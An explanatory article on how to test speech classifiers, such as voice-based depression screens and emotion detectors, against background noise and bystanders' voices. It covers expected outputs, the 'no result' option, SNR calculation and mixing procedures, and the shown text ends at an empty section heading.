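# Testing speech classifiers against background noise and other people's voices

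## What a speech classifier hears and what it reports

A speech classifier is a model that assigns a recording of speech, or each moment of it, to one of several classes. Developers have built such models to estimate whether a speaker is depressed, what emotion a voice expresses, whether a caller is the account holder, or whether a voice came from a machine. The output usually describes one person, the target speaker, but the recording often also contains traffic, a fan, a television, or people in the next room. Testing a classifier against noise and other voices means measuring how much those sounds change its output for the target speaker.

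A depression screen taken at home can record more than one voice. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) asked adults in the United States and Canada to answer the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds, using the microphone of their own device. If a woman does this at her kitchen table while her brother is on the phone in the next room with the door open, the microphone can pick up his voice beneath hers and in some of her pauses. The screen still returns a single result, which is treated as hers.

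Screens of this kind are still experimental; the American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (2026) calls voice analysis "not yet ready for use in practice". Their inner workings are unusually open to inspection, though. Kintsugi, whose tool Mazur and colleagues evaluated, has closed its commercial operations and released its core work. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) documents a later Kintsugi model from audio to score. Using the two descriptions, a reader can follow the woman's recording step by step and check at each step whether anything separates her voice from her brother's.

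### What reaches the microphone

A microphone measures air pressure, and pressures from different sources add up. *Noise-Robust Target-Speaker Voice Activity Detection Through Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2025) writes the recording as a sum:

x[t] = s_target[t] + s_other[t] + v[t]

t is the sample number, s_target is the speech of the person of interest, s_other is everyone else's speech, and v is background noise. The file contains only their sum, x. Kintsugi's later model takes single-channel audio at 16,000 samples a second, so the file lacks the small differences between two microphones that might show where each voice came from. Software that needs s_target alone has to estimate it from x.

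Ambient noise is any sound, such as traffic, a fan or music, that is not intelligible speech from an individual. It can drown out the woman's quieter syllables and distort the measurements, but it has no mood or identity of its own. A second voice is one intelligible person other than the target speaker, in this case the brother. His speech has a pitch, a pace and pauses, which are everything the classifier measures, so the classifier can produce a plausible answer from his voice alone. Babble, the sound of many people talking at once, falls between the two because a detector may treat it as speech, but a listener cannot follow any single talker.

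The effect of any of these sounds depends partly on its level, which engineers give in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale of ratios. For everyday sound, the reference point, 0 dB, is roughly the faintest tone a healthy young ear can detect. Merck Manuals' *Sound Levels* lists a whisper at 30 dB, normal conversation at 60 dB and a lawnmower at 90 dB. Each increase of 20 dB multiplies the sound pressure by ten and the intensity by a hundred.

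Tests of speech classifiers give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, as the level of the target speech minus the level of the added sound. If a woman's voice reaches her phone at 60 dB and her brother's at 40 dB, the SNR is 20 dB and his sound pressure is a tenth of hers. If someone then switches on a vacuum cleaner and its noise reaches the phone at 70 dB, the level given in the American Academy of Audiology's 2023 noise chart, the SNR falls to −10 dB and the noise is louder than the speech. A single SNR for the whole recording can be misleading because, when the woman pauses, the only voice recorded is her brother's.

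### From sound to label

A voice activity detector (VAD) usually runs first and marks the parts of the file that contain speech, so that later steps can skip the rest. *Speech activity detection with Silero VAD*, a manual page for the phonetics program Praat, describes one common detector. Silero splits the sound into 32-millisecond frames and gives each frame a probability of containing speech. With the standard settings, a speech segment starts when the probability exceeds 0.5 and ends once the probability has stayed below 0.35 for 0.1 seconds. The program drops segments shorter than 0.25 seconds and merges neighbouring segments less than 0.2 seconds apart.

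These rules don't distinguish between speakers. If the brother is loud enough to push a frame past 0.5 while his sister hesitates, the detector passes the frame on as speech, and the merging rule can join her sentence and his into one segment. The model card for Kintsugi's later model, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, specifies at least 30 seconds of speech after voice activity detection, and an ordinary detector would count his speech toward that minimum along with hers.

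Some detectors do distinguish between speakers. *Adaptive Speaker Embedding Self-Augmentation for Personal Voice Activity Detection* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the system first takes an enrolment sample, a recording of the target speaker, and then looks for that voice in the mixture. The home screen has no enrolment sample, because the only recording of the woman is her answer, which also contains her brother's voice.

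The classifier then bases its decision on measurements called features. One standard set, eGeMAPS, has 88 of them. *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026) describes them as statistics, such as means, standard deviations and slopes, computed over pitch, loudness, vocal tract resonances and measures of voice quality. Many systems add cepstral coefficients, which compactly describe the shape of the sound spectrum in each short frame. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reports that the patterns researchers commonly associate with depression include slower speech, longer or more frequent pauses, flatter pitch and a quieter voice.

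The algorithms compute these features from all the sound in a frame. When two people talk at once, a simple pitch tracker still returns one pitch, which may belong to either of them or to neither. If the brother talks through his sister's silences, her pauses look shorter, which makes the recording look less like the depressed pattern. But if his faint voice lowers the average loudness of the detected speech, the recording looks more like that pattern. So it is hard to predict which way a second voice will push the result.

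Discarding frames without speech does not always help, because silence can be informative. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) used Silero to remove non-speech frames from the cepstral coefficients, but computed the eGeMAPS features on the unmasked audio, on the grounds that silence often goes with signs of depression. That is sensible for a clean recording, but in the kitchen the measurements would include every sound in the woman's pauses.

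Newer systems supplement or replace these measurements with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a stretch of audio. Abramenko and colleagues take theirs from Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025) lists the features that the earlier Kintsugi tool combined: cepstral coefficients, a spectrogram, a general speech embedding of 1,024 numbers, and a speaker embedding of 512 numbers. A speaker embedding describes what makes a voice recognisable, but it did not solve the problem of other people's voices here, because the tool only added it to the other input features and never compared it with a known sample of the woman's voice.

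WavLM, another embedding model, is a partial exception. *WavLM* (2021) reports mixing a second utterance or noise into training recordings and teaching the network to predict only the content of the "main speaker". But *SA-WavLM* (2024) points out that the main speaker is whoever talks for longer, since the added voice always covered less than half of the mixture. If the brother talks for longer than his sister, he counts as the main speaker even if she is the person under test.

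Pooling then combines the numbers from many frames into one list. Abramenko and colleagues average the embeddings over each 30-second segment, score every segment, and average the scores. Averaging gives each frame the same weight whoever produced it, so a talkative bystander can affect the result more than a hesitant target speaker. The pooled list doesn't record when each sound occurred or who made it, so a program that removes the frames in which only the brother speaks must do so before pooling.

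A small neural network turns the pooled list into a score. Kintsugi trained its networks to match the PHQ-9, a questionnaire with nine questions about symptoms over the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27. Mazur and colleagues scaled the output to between 0 and 1 and used two thresholds to turn it into a label. A score above 0.5631 meant "Signs of Depression Detected", and a score below 0.4449 meant "Signs of Depression Not Detected". For scores in between, the tool returned "Further Evaluation Recommended", which left the decision to a clinician.

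At this point the classifier can raise a false alarm, reporting depression in someone who does not have it, or miss depression in someone who does. Moving the thresholds makes one error rarer and the other more common, and Mazur and colleagues leave the balance to the needs of the clinic. The middle band catches scores that are too borderline to classify either way. It does not catch a clear score that came from the wrong person, because the thresholds are applied only to the score and not to who was speaking.

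### A label for a person, an input from a room

The woman is the target speaker. The target class, which the developers built the classifier to detect, is "depressed", defined in this screen as a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more. The two terms are easy to confuse, especially in systems whose target class is "the enrolled user". In a depression screen, the class isn't tied to a particular person, so the brother can belong to it without being the target speaker. He may be depressed when his sister is not, or he may only sound subdued through a doorway. If his voice produces the label on her result, the output is a misattribution, meaning a finding about one person that another person's speech caused.

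A speech classifier's label describes one person, but its input includes every sound the microphone picks up in the room. This mismatch hardly shows in training, because the developers arrange for only one person to be in the room. Each recording in Abramenko and colleagues' data is of "a single talker, the person to whom the above labels apply", and the instructions told participants to avoid background noise. One of their training methods also assumes a single talker. It pushes the model to give similar scores to two clips from the same person, which makes sense only if both clips do contain that person's voice.

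According to Kintsugi's model card, the model is "Intended only for audio containing a single voice speaking English", and its performance may degrade in noise. A user at home can easily record a second voice without noticing, and the output will not reveal it. The model returns a depression score and an anxiety score, with no field for the number of speakers. The company's data release, *dam-dataset*, has columns for what appear to be automatic ratings of each recording's noisiness and loudness, but it also has no column for the number of voices.

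This shows that the published design has no step that would reliably stop the model from failing when a second person talks, so a test is needed to find out whether it does fail.

### Four kinds of speech classifier

Depression screens report a person's state. Other speech classifiers report who is speaking, what kind of speaker it is, what has just happened in a conversation, or whether a voice is synthetic. The same second voice can cause different errors in each kind of classifier, and the table lists possible ones.

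| What the classifier reports | Example of a target class | Possible false alarm | Possible miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trait or state of a person | "angry" | A bystander shouts, and the output describes the calm target speaker as angry | A bystander's cheerful chatter dilutes the anger in the target speaker's voice |
| The identity or type of the speaker | "the enrolled user" | A stranger addresses the device while the enrolled user talks in the background | A bystander's voice blends with the user's, and the match fails |
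| An event in a conversation | "the user has finished speaking" | A bystander's closing remark, followed by silence, passes for the end of the user's turn | A bystander keeps talking, so the system goes on waiting |
| Whether a voice is synthetic | "synthetic" | A smart speaker talks behind a real caller | A live person talks over a cloned voice |

Errors about conversational events are the easiest to notice, because the user is there when they happen. Yang, Huzaifah and colleagues (2026), in *Foreground Voice Activity Detection*, describe three of them in voice agents, programs that hold a spoken conversation. Background speech can enter the transcript and draw an irrelevant reply. It can keep the agent listening permanently, because the silence it is waiting for never comes. It can also trigger a false "barge-in", in which the agent mistakes a bystander's remark for an interruption by the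 user and stops talking. *FireRedChat* (2025), which presents a voice interaction system, reports that such systems "are often spuriously interrupted by non-primary speakers". A user who meets one of these failures can repeat the request or move somewhere quieter.

The woman in the kitchen has no such cue. She sees a label but has no independent measurement to check it against, and neither she nor her doctor has reason to think of the phone call next door. Misattribution therefore seems most serious in classifiers that report a trait or state, even if it turns out to be more frequent in other classifiers.

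The four kinds also differ in what counts as an error. A fraud team might want a synthetic-voice detector to report a cloned voice anywhere in the recording, including a bystander's. A depression screen should ignore the brother, however clearly the microphone picked him up.

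## Deciding what the right answer is when other sounds are present

Before mixing any audio, a tester has to write down what the classifier should output for each recording. The choice seems easy for the recording of the woman in the kitchen, because the output should describe her whatever her brother is doing. It is harder if she leaves the room and only he is talking, or if a blender covers half of her answer. If testers wait until they have seen the outputs to decide, they can usually find a reason to accept each one.

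### The table of conditions

The simplest design varies whether the target speaker is talking and what else the microphone picks up: nothing, ambient noise, a second voice from the target class, or a second voice from another class. The table below gives the correct outputs for the depression screen and for an anger detector that labels every few seconds of a support call and alerts a supervisor when the customer sounds angry.

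| Target speaker | Added sound | Depression screen | Anger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | None | Her own class | The customer's own emotion |
| Talking | Ambient noise | Her own class, or no result if the noise hides too much speech | The customer's own emotion, or no result if the noise hides too much speech |
| Talking | Second voice, target class | Her own class, though the bystander is depressed | The customer's own emotion, though a bystander is shouting |
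| Talking | Second voice, another class | Her own class, though the bystander is not depressed | The customer's own emotion, though a bystander is chatting calmly |
| Silent | None | No result | No result, no alert |
| Silent | Ambient noise | No result | No result, no alert |
| Silent | Second voice, target class | No result | No result, no alert |
| Silent | Second voice, another class | No result | No result, no alert |

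The rows with a talking target need target speakers of both classes. If the woman and her brother are both depressed, the screen will output "depressed" whichever voice it used, so the recording can't show whether it used the wrong one. A recording of a woman who is not depressed, with her depressed brother talking behind her, can show a false alarm, and a recording with the classes reversed can show a miss.

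The rows with a silent target give the clearest evidence of misattribution, though they are easy to leave out. If the target is silent, any finding about her must have come from something else, whereas a wrong label when both people talk could mean either that the classifier used the brother's voice or only that his voice covered hers. Few developers seem to have designed for the silent case. In *Explainable Transformer-CNN Fusion for Noise-Robust Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chakrabarty, Bishwas and Chatterjee (2025) summarise 13 earlier studies of emotion recognition in noise. They credit only one, a 2023 system called NRSER, with avoiding outputs on recordings that contain only background sound.

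A recording without target speech has no meaningful SNR, so the tester can instead play the added sound at the same level as in the matching row where the target speaker talks.

### Why "no result" has to be an allowed output

A classifier that can only output "depressed" or "not depressed" has no correct output for the lower half of the table. Defaulting to "not depressed" is unsafe because a doctor would read it as a negative screen, even though the person never spoke. In the anger detector, labelling silence "not angry" would lower the customer's average anger score for the call, so a furious customer who spent ten minutes on hold could appear calm.

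Kintsugi's first tool had something close to a no-result output, a middle band for borderline scores labelled "Further Evaluation Recommended". Mazur and colleagues report that 920 of 4,456 validation recordings, about 20%, fell into that band. The study also excluded 6,574 participants with invalid audio files before the evaluation. A missing target speaker is a separate reason to give no result, and it helps if the classifier logs which reason applied.

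The "no result" option also needs a limit, because a program that always returned it would pass every row with a silent target but be useless. Returning "no result" for difficult recordings can also make the accuracy figures look better. The tool's sensitivity of 71.3% (the share of depressed people it detected) and specificity of 73.5% (the share of people without depression it cleared) cover only the 3,536 recordings that got a definite label. *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* describes tuning code that also leaves out indeterminate recordings, though it lets the user cap their share. The tester should therefore write down where "no result" is required, where it is tolerable, and where it is a failure, as it would be for a clear recording of one person talking.

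### When noise changes the label

The table is based on the assumption that adding a sound doesn't change the target speaker's own class, which may not be true of emotion. The labels in IEMOCAP, a widely used emotion dataset, come from people who listened to the recordings and rated the emotion. If they would have rated the noisy version differently, the original label may be wrong for that version.

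In the doctoral thesis *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development*, Jaiswal (2023) tested this with listeners. Jaiswal took 900 clips from IEMOCAP, 100 for each combination of low, middle and high valence (how negative or positive the speaker sounds) and activation (how calm or excited), and altered each clip in ten ways to make 9,000 noisy versions. Four alterations added environmental sounds such as rain, coughing or a creaking door. The other six distorted the clip, for example by changing its speed or pitch, adding reverberation, or inserting a laugh or a sob.

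The study used 147 online raters, three for each pair of clips. They listened to the original and altered versions together and judged whether the emotion was the same. If they thought it was different, they gave the altered version a new rating.

Environmental sounds, even loud ones, changed the valence in at most 5% of clips and the activation in at most 1%, whatever the type of sound. Added crying changed the valence in 20% of clips and the activation in 22%. Slowing the whole clip changed the valence in 28%, and lowering the pitch changed it in 29%. Jaiswal calls the environmental sounds perception-retaining and the other changes perception-altering, and argues that developers should not train or test a model on perception-altering noise with the original labels.

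The choice of noise changed how robust the models appeared, though not always in the same direction. Jaiswal scored them by unweighted average recall, which is the share of each class that the model labels correctly, averaged over the classes. With three classes, guessing gives 0.33. One model trained on clean speech scored 0.67 for activation on clean clips and 0.50 on clips with perception-retaining noise, but it looked less robust when the test also included perception-altering noise, scoring 0.40.

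When Jaiswal trained the same type of model on noisy clips and tested it on the same kinds of noise, the order reversed. The model scored 0.60 with perception-retaining noise and 0.66 with all the noises, almost as high as on clean speech. This apparent gain is hard to trust because the scoring counted the original label as correct even on clips that people might hear differently with the noise added.

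Jaiswal also ran an algorithm that tried up to five added noises per clip to find one that changed the model's output. The text of the thesis gives a success rate of 35% with perception-retaining noises and 48.5% with all noises. A table lists lower rates for the individual models, though most of them also have a higher rate with all noises.

The split is coarse because it applies to whole categories of noise. About four in five of the clips with added crying kept their original rating, so dropping that category discards many usable clips. More importantly for a test of misattribution, none of the added sounds contained another person talking, so the results can't establish whether a bystander's speech is perception-retaining. The closest sounds tested, laughs and sobs, did change the ratings.

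The raters may also have been describing the clip rather than the speaker. Jaiswal asked whether the two clips had the same emotion, and a rater who hears a sob in the background may reasonably call the clip sadder even though the speaker's voice has not changed. If the tester then changed the expected output to "sad", the answer key would contain the error the test is meant to catch, which is attributing the emotion of a background sound to the speaker.

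It seems better to ask raters about one identified speaker and to keep the clean recording's label when the only change is an added sound. If most raters can no longer judge that speaker's emotion, "no result" becomes an acceptable answer. If the tester has changed the pitch or speed of the target voice, Jaiswal's objection applies fully and the clip needs a new label.

### Labels that do not depend on listening

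A diagnosis does not depend on how the recording sounds. Veeva's *kintsugi voice device study*, a trial listing, describes a pilot in which a psychiatrist interviews each participant and diagnoses them by standard criteria, and the model then receives the interview audio. Adding vacuum cleaner noise to the file afterwards would not change the diagnosis, the PHQ-9 totals behind Kintsugi's other labels, who is speaking, or whether a voice is synthetic.

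So tests of a depression screen should include both perception-retaining and perception-altering noise. If an added sob changes the result, that is an error, even if every human listener would also find the recording sadder. If a blender drowns out the woman's whole answer, her correct class stays the same, but the correct output is "no result" because the noise has hidden the evidence.

Acted emotion falls in between. RAVDESS, one of the four datasets that Chakrabarty and colleagues used, contains recordings of professional actors performing set sentences in different emotions. The researchers added noise from a fish market. This doesn't change which emotion the actor performed, but listeners may no longer be able to hear it, so a tester who uses acted speech should still check some of the noisy clips with listeners.

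### Whose voice counts

The tester and the classifier also have to use the same target speaker. Canary Speech, a company that sells a screen for depression and anxiety, starts its analysis once it has "40 seconds of the patient's voice" from a medical visit, and can use a single-channel recording. To measure those 40 seconds, the software needs a rule for deciding which voice is the patient's. Several rules are possible, and each can select the wrong person.

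A system with an enrolment sample follows the voice in that sample. This is the most explicit rule, but it assumes that the enrolled person is the one who needs the result. If the woman answers from her husband's account while he talks nearby, the system will score his speech instead of hers.

Choosing the loudest voice works well when one person holds the phone and everyone else is far away. It is a poor rule for a depression screen because depressed people often speak quietly, so it would tend to fail for the people the screen is supposed to find. For example, a cheerful brother at the same table could easily be louder than his depressed sister.

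Choosing whoever speaks longest, as WavLM's training in effect does, has a similar weakness. *Development of a digital biomarker and intervention for subclinical depression* quotes the psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin, who wrote in 1921 that depressed patients "become mute in the middle of a sentence". In a consultation with such a patient, the clinician may well speak longest, and the rule would then choose the clinician instead of the patient.

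Researchers who study how children learn language often treat the person wearing the recorder as the target speaker. Sheth, Borst and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Benchmarking Datasets from Long-Form Recordings*, define the "key child" as the child wearing the recorder. If a sister wears it for an hour, she becomes the key child under this definition. Even when the right child is wearing the recorder, people do not always agree about who is making a sound. Sheth and colleagues compared a second human annotator's labels with the reference labels using the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 100 for perfect agreement. The annotator scored 79.7 for the key child and 60.4 for other children, so a tester should not expect software to match such labels perfectly.

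The target can also be a person named in a typed prompt, such as "What did Amy say?" If the system has only a description of Amy's voice, it may mistake any woman who fits that description for Amy.

### PALM-Bench and the absent speaker

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *PALM-Bench*, made the absent target part of the task. Their benchmark tests audio-language models, which take a recording and a written question and return text. If s is the person named in the question and S_audio is the set of people who speak in the recording, the rule for questions about what someone said is:

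correct output = an answer about s, if s ∈ S_audio; a refusal, if s ∉ S_audio

If a model is asked to summarise Amy's remarks and Amy is not in the recording, it should say that she doesn't speak and there is nothing to summarise. The recordings contain one to four speakers. For recordings without the target speaker, the researchers used a speaker embedding model to sort other people's voices into four levels of similarity to the target's. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by detecting only that the voice is a man's.

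In one published example, the models had to determine whether the speaker was Amy, and the correct answer was no. Without any information about her voice, all five models answered that they could not tell. With a plain description of her voice, three of the five wrongly identified the speaker as Amy. When they were also prompted to reason step by step, all five made this mistake, citing traits that many other women share, such as a fast pace and varied intonation. A single example doesn't give an error rate, and across the benchmark such reasoning helped some models and hurt others. But on the recognition task with one speaker, no combination of model and prompt scored above 58.7 out of 100 when another language model graded the answers.

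Wang and colleagues expect a definite "no, that isn't Amy" and mark "cannot determine" as wrong. For a depression screen, the two answers should count as equally correct when the woman is silent, because both prevent a false finding about her. The benchmark also covers only some of the cases in the table. Its speakers take turns, with half a second of silence between them, so it tests whether a model detects that someone is absent but not whether it can follow one voice while another talks over it.

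### Choosing sound levels and a pass mark

These tests have no standard level of background sound. In the studies that Chakrabarty and colleagues summarise, the SNR ranges from −10 to 35 dB. Their own method scales the noise by a random factor relative to the loudest peak in each clip, so the noise level varies but does not correspond to any particular room. Research on depression screens offers little guidance either. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) reports that this research has mostly consisted of small studies in highly controlled settings.

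The intended use is a better guide. Kintsugi's slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website describe software that runs in the background of a telehealth visit or care-management call. The second voice is usually the clinician's. If both voices reach the software on one channel, they may be about equally loud, so a test near 0 dB with the two people taking turns would be realistic. For the woman in her kitchen, a brother's voice 20 dB below hers is more plausible. A developer could choose test levels by measuring a few dozen real sessions, with consent, and using both a typical level and one from the worst tenth.

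The pass mark should also depend on how the classifier will be used. The trial record in BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* describes a device for detecting signs of a current moderate to severe depressive episode in patients aged 22 and older. Licensed providers are meant to use it to supplement a complete evaluation. A false alarm therefore leads mainly to a follow-up conversation, while a miss may leave a depressed patient without one.

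Percentages are easier to judge when converted to numbers of patients. Mazur and colleagues cite a US prevalence of 8.6% for major depressive episodes, which would mean 86 depressed people among 1,000 patients. If every patient received a definite label at the accuracy quoted above, the tool would correctly flag about 61 of the 86 and wrongly flag about 242 of the other 914. If second voices lowered both sensitivity and specificity by five percentage points, the tool would produce about 46 more false alarms and miss about four more depressed patients. A clinic that could handle only 20 extra follow-ups per 1,000 patients could accept a fall in specificity of at most about two points.

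The pass mark should be much stricter for the rows with a silent target, because every definite label there is a finding about someone who said nothing. There should also be a separate limit on how often the classifier returns "no result" while the target speaker is talking. One example in Kintsugi's tuning code requires a sensitivity of at least 80%, allows up to 35% of recordings to be indeterminate, and then maximizes specificity. With a limit that high, a screen could pass a noise test while returning no result for a third of the patients.

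The tester should set the classifier's thresholds on clean recordings and keep them fixed for the noisy ones. Otherwise the tester could easily widen the indeterminate band after seeing the errors, until few enough remained for the classifier to pass.

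## Making the noisy test recordings

Testers usually make these recordings on a computer by adding other sounds to clean, labeled speech, which engineers call mixing. This works because adding two files sample by sample gives roughly what one microphone would have recorded. Hansen and Bořil (2016), in *Robustness in Speech, Speaker, and Language Recognition*, describe mixing as the most common way to obtain noisy speech, since researchers can reuse the same clean recordings with any noise at any level. They say its main weakness is that the people recorded weren't talking in the noise.

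### The mixing procedure

1. Choose clean recordings of target speakers with known labels. Listen to a sample of them, because a "clean" recording made at home may already contain a television.
2. Find the parts where the target speaker is talking. Run a voice activity detector on the clean file and save its output. If it ran on the finished mixture, it would mark the second voice as well.
3. Add room effects, such as echoes and muffling, to any sound that should seem to come from elsewhere in the room. Do this before measuring levels, because these effects change them.
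4. Measure the level of the speech over its active parts, and the level of the added sound over the parts where it is audible.
5. Multiply the added sound by the gain, g, that produces the wanted SNR.
6. Place the added sound. Decide when it starts and whether it overlaps the speech, fills the pauses or does both, then add the two files together.
7. Check for clipping. An audio file has a largest value it can store, usually written as 1, and any sample above it gets flattened. If the sum goes over, multiply the whole mixture by a number below 1, which leaves the SNR unchanged.
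8. Save the clean twin, which is the same recording without the added sound. Keep a note of the gain, the start time, the source files and the random seed (the number that makes a program's random choices repeatable).

If the classifier gives the woman one label on the clean twin and another on the mixture, the added sound must have caused the change, because nothing else differs. Yang and colleagues extend this comparison in their Mix-Interference benchmark, where five versions of each clip differ only in the level of the competing voice.

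Scaling recordings to avoid clipping can spoil this comparison. Yang and colleagues scale every mixture so that its highest peak is 0.95. If a tester does this file by file, the versions with louder noise end up with quieter target speech, and many classifiers use loudness as a feature. It is safer to find the smallest scaling factor that any version of a clip needs and apply it to every version, including the twin.

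Procedures designed for training data can cause the same problem. In *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge*, Reddy, Beyrami and colleagues (2020) set each training mixture to a random overall level within a 20 dB range. That variety helps train a noise suppressor, but in a test it would add loudness differences unrelated to the noise.

Every classifier in a comparison should receive the same noisy files. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026), a comparison of programs that compress audio, generated its noisy files once from a fixed seed, so no program could do better by happening to get easier noise. A tester can repeat the mixing with a few other seeds to find out how much the random choice of noise affects the results.

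In the rows with a silent target speaker, deleting the woman's speech leaves a gap. Background from the same recording is a better way to fill it than zeros, which would create an unnaturally perfect silence that the classifier might react to.

### Calculating the gain

The usual measure of level is the root mean square (RMS). To calculate it, square every sample, average the squares and take the square root:

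RMS = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) / N)

The gain is then:

g = (speech RMS / noise RMS) × 10^(−SNR/20)

Suppose the woman's speech has an RMS of 0.05, a fan recording has an RMS of 0.02, and the tester wants an SNR of 10 dB. The ratio of speech RMS to noise RMS is 2.5, and 10^(−10/20) is about 0.316, so g is about 0.79. Multiplying the fan noise by 0.79 lowers its RMS to about 0.016, which is 10 dB below her speech.

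The formula gives the wrong noise level if the speech RMS includes the speaker's pauses. Suppose she talks for half the file and is silent for the rest. The silent half adds almost nothing to the sum of squares but doubles the number of samples, so the RMS over the whole file is about 0.035. The gain is then about 0.56 instead of 0.79. The tester labels the file "10 dB", but the SNR while she is speaking is 13 dB.

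Speech files that are half silence are not unusual. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, found that speech filled only 47% of a typical clip in RAVDESS, the dataset of acted emotion. For this reason, *Single-Microphone Speech Enhancement and Separation Using Deep Learning* (2018) calls leaving out the silent parts "crucial".

In a depression screen, the mistake would also make the test easier for depressed speakers, who tend to pause more. If one speaker talks for 70% of her recording and another for 40%, measuring over the whole file makes the noise about 1.5 dB too quiet for the first and 4 dB too quiet for the second. A difference in error rates between depressed speakers and others could therefore come from the mixing.

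Silence in the added sound has the opposite effect. If a barking dog is audible for a tenth of the file, averaging over the whole file makes the barks seem 10 dB quieter, so the formula makes them 10 dB too loud. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by measuring only segments in which both speech and noise are active. Kovalev and Manocha measure each sound over its own active samples, and for their artificial intermittent sounds this differed from the whole-clip method by 10 to 22 dB.

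A tester can measure the speech level with a standard method, recommendation P.56 from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), *Objective measurement of active speech level* (revised in 2026). It is meant as a reference for checking that other methods give the same result.

Some datasets set levels with measures other than RMS. *LibriMix* (2020), a collection of mixtures for training programs that separate voices, uses LUFS, a unit of perceived loudness. It draws each talker's loudness at random from an 8 dB range, so two talkers never differ by more than 8 dB. That suits a telehealth call in which both people are about equally loud, but it leaves out the brother in the next room, who might be 20 dB quieter than his sister. An SNR means little to other people unless the test report names the measure used to calculate it.

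### Choosing the added sound

A steady sound such as a fan has nearly the same level throughout, so its SNR is easy to state and the result is easy to repeat. Intermittent sounds such as clattering dishes are more typical of a kitchen, but their effect can depend on whether they fall on a word or in a pause. Each clip therefore needs several versions with different timings. Kovalev and Manocha used white noise, four nearly continuous recorded sounds (church bells, a hand saw, sheep and insects) and two sparse ones (a ticking clock and breaking glass). A home test would need a similar range from continuous to sparse, but with different sounds.

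When the background noise is speech, the number of voices matters as well as their level. Krishnamurthy and Hansen (2009), in *Babble Noise*, distinguish a single competing speaker, babble in which a listener can catch an occasional word, and a large crowd that merges into a rumble. They asked 12 listeners to sort recordings of two to ten voices into babble or crowd noise. The listeners had the most trouble with four to six voices, which the researchers treat as the transition from babble to crowd noise.

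Krishnamurthy and Hansen explain the change by measuring the spectrum. One person's speech moves between very different sounds, such as an "s" and an "ee". When several people talk at once, these differences average out, and with enough voices the result approaches steady noise with the spectrum of speech. A crowd can hide the target speaker's voice, but it doesn't have one person's pitch or pauses, which a classifier could mistake for hers. Misattribution is therefore most likely to show up with a single second voice. A tester who also wants babble and crowd noise could use three voices for babble and nine for a crowd, which avoids the ambiguous range.

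Krishnamurthy and Hansen also tested a program that decides whether a voice belongs to a group of known speakers. They report its equal error rate, which is the error rate when wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally common. It averaged 9.25% on clean speech and 27.94% with one to nine background voices at an SNR of 10 dB. At the same SNR, the program did better when its training recordings had roughly as many background voices as the test recordings. So a result for "babble at 10 dB" is hard to interpret without the number of voices.

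Emotion classifiers can also do worse in babble than in other noise. Tzeng, Busso and Lee (2025), in *Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation*, tested a classifier trained on clean podcast speech with four emotions. At −5 dB, its F1 score (from 0 to 1) was 0.30 in babble, compared with 0.43 and 0.45 in two collections of other noises. At 10 dB, all three scores were between 0.55 and 0.57. A test that used only ambient noise, or only mild noise levels, would have missed most of this weakness.

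Babble made by mixing separate monologues has more people talking at once than real babble does. In a mix of five monologues, all five people talk almost all the time. Krishnamurthy and Hansen note that five people in a real room would more likely form two conversations, with two people talking at any moment and the pair changing as people take turns. They built their simulated conversations from recorded telephone calls, so the turn-taking is real.

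### Choosing the second voice

The second voices should come from both classes, for the reasons given with the table of conditions. Their labels must be as reliable as the target speakers', so the easiest source is other participants in the same dataset. This also helps keep differences in recording equipment from revealing the class. If all the depressed second voices came from a clinic's recordings and all the others from audiobooks, the classifier might respond to differences between the microphones instead of the voices.

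Sex matters because men's and women's voices usually differ in pitch, which may help a system tell them apart. In Krishnamurthy and Hansen's speaker test, the targets were all men and the background voices were all women, so the results don't cover two people who sound alike. A tester should include same-sex pairs and, if possible, relatives such as two sisters, who might not differ in pitch the way the woman and her brother do.

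The language of the second voice is likely to matter most when a classifier uses words. Krishnamurthy and Hansen argue that English babble should disrupt English speech recognition more than foreign-language babble, though they didn't test this. For a screen based on the sound of the voice, a brother speaking Spanish could be as misleading as one speaking English. Testing both languages would help show whether the classifier is reacting to his words or to his voice.

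Distance changes more than loudness. Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, needed distant talkers for a test of voice agents that can listen and speak at the same time. They synthesised 100 remarks in a different voice from the user's, on unrelated topics, and processed each one in three ways:

- They lowered the volume by 15 dB.
- They applied a 3 kHz low-pass filter, which mostly removes the sound above that frequency and makes the voice muffled.
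- They added an echo, a copy of the voice 100 milliseconds later and 10 dB quieter.

This recipe is quick and easy to repeat, but its echo fits a large space better than a kitchen. Sound travels about 34 metres in 100 milliseconds, so the echo would have to come from a wall roughly 17 metres away. The 15 dB is a reduction from the voice's original volume. It equals the SNR only if the two voices started at the same level and the filter removed little energy, so a tester who uses the recipe should still measure both voices and calculate g.

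Lin and colleagues processed the user's own voice differently when the user turned to speak to someone else. They lowered it by only 8 dB, reduced the frequencies above 4 kHz by 5 dB and added two reflections. A voice agent should ignore both strangers' speech and the user's asides. A depression screen should ignore strangers, but a woman's aside to her brother is still her own speech, so the tester has to decide in advance whether to count it.

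A room impulse response gives a more realistic result than a single echo. It is a recording of how a room responds to a very short sound, including all the reflections, and software can apply it to any dry recording. Reddy and colleagues used responses from rooms in which sound took between 0.3 and 1.3 seconds to fade by 60 dB. If the woman sits some distance from her phone, her own voice needs room effects too, in both the noisy recording and its clean twin.

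### Overlapping speech and speech in pauses

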